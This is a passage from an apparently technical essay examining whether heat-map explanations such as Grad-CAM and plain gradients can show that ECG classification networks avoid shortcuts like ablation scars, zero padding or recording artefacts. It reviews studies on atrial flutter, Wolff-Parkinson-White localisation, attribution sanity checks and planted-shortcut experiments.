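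Researchers can't edit age out of an ECG as they could remove a pacing spike. The closest alternative is to compare recordings of the same person over time. Attia's patients with ECGs over several decades included a few who stayed healthy throughout. Running a disease-detection network on recordings like theirs would show how much its score rises as a healthy person gets older. If the score rose much faster than the real risk at each age, that would suggest the network gives age too much weight.

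## Heat maps offered as proof that no shortcut was used

Some papers on ECG networks present heat maps as evidence that the network does not use shortcuts. The maps highlight waves that a cardiologist would examine, so the researchers infer that the network reads those waves for signs of disease. *X-Beat* (2026), which classifies pictures of ECGs, concludes from Grad-CAM maps that the network's decisions rest on the trace and "not spurious layout cues". *Generalizable Hybrid Wavelet–Deep Learning Architecture for Robust Arrhythmia Detection* similarly concludes that its network does not rely on noise or artefacts. Whether these conclusions hold depends on where the likely shortcuts would appear on the map.

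### Maps centred on the atria

In typical atrial flutter, an electrical wave circles the right atrium and passes through a narrow strip of muscle called the cavotricuspid isthmus. Doctors can usually cure it by destroying a line of tissue across the strip, a procedure called ablation. Other atrial tachycardias start or circulate elsewhere, often in the left atrium, and are harder to treat. They can look like typical flutter on an ECG. Sau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence from other atrial tachycardia*, trained a network to tell them apart. The labels came from procedures in which doctors examined the rhythm with catheters inside the heart.

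The data covered 288 patients at Hammersmith Hospital in London, 147 with typical flutter and 141 with another tachycardia. All the ECGs came from a single recording system. The team trained the network on 13,500 five-second segments from 231 patients and tested it on one segment from each of the other 57. The network classified 86% of the test segments correctly, with an AUC of 0.94. Nine heart rhythm specialists had a median accuracy of 79% on the same ECGs.

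Sau and colleagues then computed plain gradient maps. The article shows one example for each class, and both highlight atrial activity rather than the QRS complex or T wave. The researchers were considering shortcuts, since they cite a skin-cancer network that learned to associate skin markings with melanoma. They conclude that their own network uses only the expected parts of the ECG, which makes them more confident about using it clinically.

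All the recordings came from a single system, so the network could not have used the make of the machine to predict the label. The maps also count against some other explanations. If the network had mainly used the ventricular rate, which was somewhat higher in the patients with other tachycardias, the QRS complexes should have stood out, but they did not.

But the two groups also differed in ways that could alter the atrial waves. Of the patients with other tachycardias, 94 (67%) had already had an ablation, compared with 11 (7%) of those with typical flutter. Ablation scars the atrium, which can change the size and shape of atrial waves. A program given only each patient's ablation history could label everyone with a previous ablation as "other tachycardia" and everyone else as "typical flutter". It would be right for 230 of the 288 patients (80%), about as accurate as the typical specialist.

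Heart surgery is a similar problem. The team excluded a few patients who had typical flutter after surgery other than a simple bypass operation, but kept 16 patients with other tachycardias who had had such surgery. In these data, any trace of that surgery on the ECG would therefore always occur with the label for other tachycardias.

A network that recognised scars would also produce maps centred on atrial activity, like those in the article. Using scars is not necessarily wrong. Sau and colleagues note that doctors take previous ablation into account and that a network could be trained to do so. But if this network already does, doctors could count the same evidence twice, as with age.

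The equipment in the room may also have differed. Few of the typical-flutter patients had 3D mapping, in which a computer tracks the catheter and draws the heart's activation. Doctors need it more often for the other tachycardias. Mapping systems use magnetic fields or weak currents, which might leave interference in the ECG. Interference is easiest to see between the QRS complexes, where the atrial waves also appear in these rhythms. But the team chose stretches without excessive noise, and nobody has shown that mapping left a trace in them.

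The maps of misclassified recordings weaken the inference further. One emphasised the QRS complex, which the authors suggest may explain the error. The other examples showed the expected focus on the atria, but the network was still wrong.

A better check would be to measure performance only in patients without a previous ablation, of whom 47 had another tachycardia and 136 had typical flutter. The team trained ten networks by cross-validation, so each patient in the training set already has a score from a network trained without that patient's data. If the AUC in patients without a previous ablation stayed close to 0.94, ablation scars could not explain the result.

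### Maps that could only highlight the QRS complex

*Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* (Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra strip of muscle connects the atria to the ventricles and activates part of the ventricles early, which gives the QRS complex a slurred start called a delta wave. The network predicts which of 24 regions of the heart contains the extra connection, to show doctors where to ablate. It learned from 8,842 simulated ECGs, all from a computer model of one healthy person's heart and chest, and correctly located about 94% of the connections in the test set.

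The researchers compared heat maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation passes gradients back through the network but discards negative ones, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the other two maps together. All three methods consistently highlighted the QRS complex and the delta wave. But the researchers had cut each recording down to the 200 milliseconds around the QRS complex before giving it to the network, so the maps could not have highlighted anything else.

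The maps could still have highlighted the wrong leads. V2 ranked as the most important, and an earlier sensitivity study of the same simulated ECGs had also picked it out. Ragonesi and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the network reflects how the heart conducts "rather than spurious correlations". But both studies used the same virtual chest. If V2 varied most because of how the heart lies under the electrodes in that chest, both studies would point to V2, and the network might fail on other people. The authors acknowledge this possibility and call their results preliminary.

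The ranking of the leads also depended partly on how the researchers arranged the data. They gave the ECG to the network as an image with one lead per column, and rearranging the columns changed the order of importance among the top leads.

It is also unclear what kind of map would have counted as evidence against the network. The maps sometimes gave little weight to features that doctors rely on, and sometimes emphasised features that doctors do not normally use. The researchers still judged the maps physiologically meaningful, relating these patterns to the spread of activation in the simulated heart. They examined maps only for ECGs that the network had classified correctly.

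Most of the shortcuts in earlier sections could not have arisen here, because simulated ECGs from one person contain no differences in hospital, machine, age or sex. The heat maps therefore add little evidence against those shortcuts. A more useful test removed from the training data all connections close to those in the test set. Accuracy fell from 94% to 89% or 87%, depending on how the researchers chose the test set. Near-duplicates in the training data therefore probably accounted for some of the original accuracy, although the smaller training sets may also have contributed to the drop.

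### Which shortcuts a plausible map can rule out

A plausible heat map, meaning one focused on the heartbeats, is evidence against a shortcut only if the shortcut would have produced a different map. Suppose one in five networks uses a shortcut, and 95% of the networks without one produce a plausible map. If the shortcut is a calibration pulse at the start of the recording, perhaps only 10% of the networks that use it would produce a plausible map, so seeing one would lower the probability of the shortcut from 20% to under 3%. If the shortcut changes the shape of the QRS complex, perhaps 90% of the networks that use it would produce a plausible map, and the probability would fall only to 19%.

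Many of the likely shortcuts on an ECG are of the second kind. If a network recognised a machine's filter by its rounded R waves, the heat map would highlight the QRS complex. It can also highlight the QRS complex when the network is picking up the patient's sex. *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found the downslope of the R wave important for telling men's ECGs from women's.

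The maps in their own experiment were harder to interpret. They trained a network to predict sex from ten-second ECGs, with 74% accuracy, and showed Grad-CAM maps to two doctors. Neither could find a waveform that the maps consistently highlighted, and both trusted the network less afterwards. The maps were mostly dark for 93% of the women's ECGs, compared with 60% of the men's. The doctors suggested that the network had learned male patterns and labelled an ECG as female when those patterns were missing. If so, a map can be almost blank because the network is responding to missing features, and a shortcut that consists of missing detail could produce a similar map.

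Other shortcuts have no particular location in the signal. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, showed this with recordings of spoken digits. They added noise to every spoken zero in the training data, and the trained network labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. In an ordinary relevance map, relevance was spread over most of the signal, much as it was for a network trained on clean recordings. The only visible difference was some relevance at the beginning and end, where nobody was speaking. When they mapped relevance by frequency instead of time, it was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. An ordinary map could fail to reveal a network's reliance on mains hum in an ECG for the same reason.

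Summarising maps over many beats or patients hides rare artefacts. *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* (2022) took the median map for each class, which hardly changes if an artefact affects only a small minority of recordings. Averaging over named segments can leave an artefact without a category, as it did with pacing spikes. *Fully Automated Diagnosis of Acute Myocardial Infarction Using Electrocardiograms* avoided averaging so that outliers would remain visible, but examined only ten random recordings per class. If an artefact occurs in 5% of recordings, a random sample of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one example.

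### Whether the map reflects the network at all

The argument so far assumes that a heat map correctly shows which parts of the ECG the network used. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues tested that assumption for twelve attribution methods in *Signal or noise?* (2026). They used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients in Utrecht and reduced each ECG to a single representative beat. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The mean AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

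One team tested heat-map methods by replacing the 30% of ECG data points that each method rated most important with values interpolated from their neighbours plus some noise, then running the networks again. If a map correctly identifies what a network relies on, performance should drop sharply. The AUC fell to about 0.65 with plain gradients, the method that Sau and colleagues used, but was still 0.92 with Grad-CAM, so the networks could perform well without most of what Grad-CAM had highlighted.

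This test may favour gradient methods because they select the points where a small change affects the score most. Grad-CAM may also do better in the Wolff-Parkinson-White network, which keeps the signal at full resolution up to the last convolutional layer.

In another experiment, the team took one network, trained to detect atrial fibrillation, and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then lose all resemblance to the original map. Maps from most methods did, but those from plain gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of the input) kept some resemblance even when the whole network was random. Part of what these maps show must therefore come from the ECG or the structure of the network rather than from training. Plain gradients did poorly on this test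 despite doing fairly well on the first.

*X-Beat* reports a correlation of −0.038 between the Grad-CAM maps of its trained network and those of an untrained one, so training clearly shaped the maps. But a network that had learned a shortcut would also show a low correlation.

Arends and colleagues also compared maps of the same ECG from networks trained from different random starting weights. The average correlation was 0.82 for SmoothGrad but 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, the method used to rank leads in the Wolff-Parkinson-White study. The disagreement may reflect real differences between the networks, since equally accurate networks can rely on different features. Either way, a reassuring map of one network is weak evidence about the next version, even if it is trained on the same data.

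Methods based on different principles also disagreed about the same network. The correlations between them were all low, so researchers who try several methods may well find one whose map looks right.

None of the networks in this study had a known shortcut, so it does not measure how often a map would miss one.

### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in images rather than ECGs. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds from photographs. In some training sets, every image in one class had an added signal, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned its shortcut, the team added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as using the shortcut if more than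 85% of these images switched to the class paired with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for each of the three signals.

They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they call scores of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
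|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Maps of an untagged image from the two networks | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlighted the tag when the network used it. The value in the second row is not much lower, so the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it. A bright spot on a suspicious object is therefore only modest evidence of a shortcut.

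The third row represents a user who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. A high value would mean that the maps contain no sign of a problem. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods failed here, but three of the four values are low, so the maps did differ between the two networks. This difference would still be hard to use, because a hospital normally has no shortcut-free network for comparison, and maps can also differ between two sound networks, as they did in Utrecht.

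None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Noise or filtering on an ECG probably resembles the blur more than the tag, because it changes the signal's texture instead of adding an object.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a network that identifies dog breeds. Participants who did not know that the network might use a spurious signal gave both the normal network and the shortcut network a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanation. With SmoothGrad maps, their median ratings were 4 for the normal network and 3 for the shortcut network. The maps made them a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the shortcut network.

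Informed participants who saw SmoothGrad maps also rated the shortcut network 3. Only those who saw a concept test rated it 2. Someone must name the suspected feature before a concept test can be run, and the test can still fail, as it did with the plateau planted in PTB-XL.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal spurious signals the user does not know about. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series such as ECGs.

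### Shortcuts that a map exposed first

Heat maps have led researchers to unexpected shortcuts in other kinds of data, such as photographers' watermarks on pictures of horses. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) reports another in recordings of brain activity. For ECGs, there seems to be no published case in which a heat map first revealed that a network was using a calibration pulse or zero padding and a further test confirmed it, though a few studies come close.

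*A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems* (2021) shows a relevance map of one correctly classified ECG, with negative relevance at the start of lead V6. The paper attributes this to breathing, which had changed the distance between the heart and the electrode, and says that the network relies partly on wrong patterns. One recording can't show that breathing predicted the label, so the breathing effect may have been a disturbance rather than a shortcut.

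*Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* reports that, for some types of heartbeat, the maps highlighted the QRS complex in one lead and the end of the other lead. It suggests that the network was possibly measuring the length of the beat. If so, the maps are consistent with the network having found either a useful sign of an abnormal rhythm or a by-product of how the researchers had cut up the recordings.

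The strongest candidate for a shortcut that an ordinary heat map missed comes from Vielhaben and colleagues, who applied their frequency method to a network that sorts single heartbeats into five types. The beats came from 47 people in a standard arrhythmia database, and the network classified 95.3% of them correctly. For one normal beat, the ordinary map highlighted the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would hope, but the frequency map assigned much of the relevance to the average voltage over the whole input. This average was the most relevant component in 44.3% of all test beats and in a larger share of normal ones. The researchers conclude that the network had learned a shortcut.

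They describe no test that altered the mean and ran the ECG network again, although they had confirmed the planted noise in the speech network by adding it to other digits. The method itself may also exaggerate the mean. If $R_n$ is the relevance of sample $n$, $x_n$ its value and $\bar x$ the mean, the relevance assigned to the mean is

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar x \sum_n \frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

The result is proportional to the mean. If the recordings are scaled so that all values are positive, the mean is large and starts with an advantage over the other components.

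If the network did use the mean, zero padding could be the reason. The researchers padded every beat to 1.5 seconds, so a 0.9-second beat is 40% zeros and a 0.6-second beat is 60% zeros. With positive values, the shorter beat has a lower mean even if its waves are just as tall, so the network could use the mean to estimate the beat's length.

Two changes to the test beats would help settle this. Adding a small constant to every value in a beat changes the mean but not the shape of the waves, so if the predictions changed, the network would be sensitive to the mean. Filling the padding with the beat's own average instead of zeros would remove the link between length and mean. If accuracy then fell, the network had probably been relying on the zero padding, although the unfamiliar filling could also cause some errors. Retraining the network on beats padded this way would separate the two explanations.
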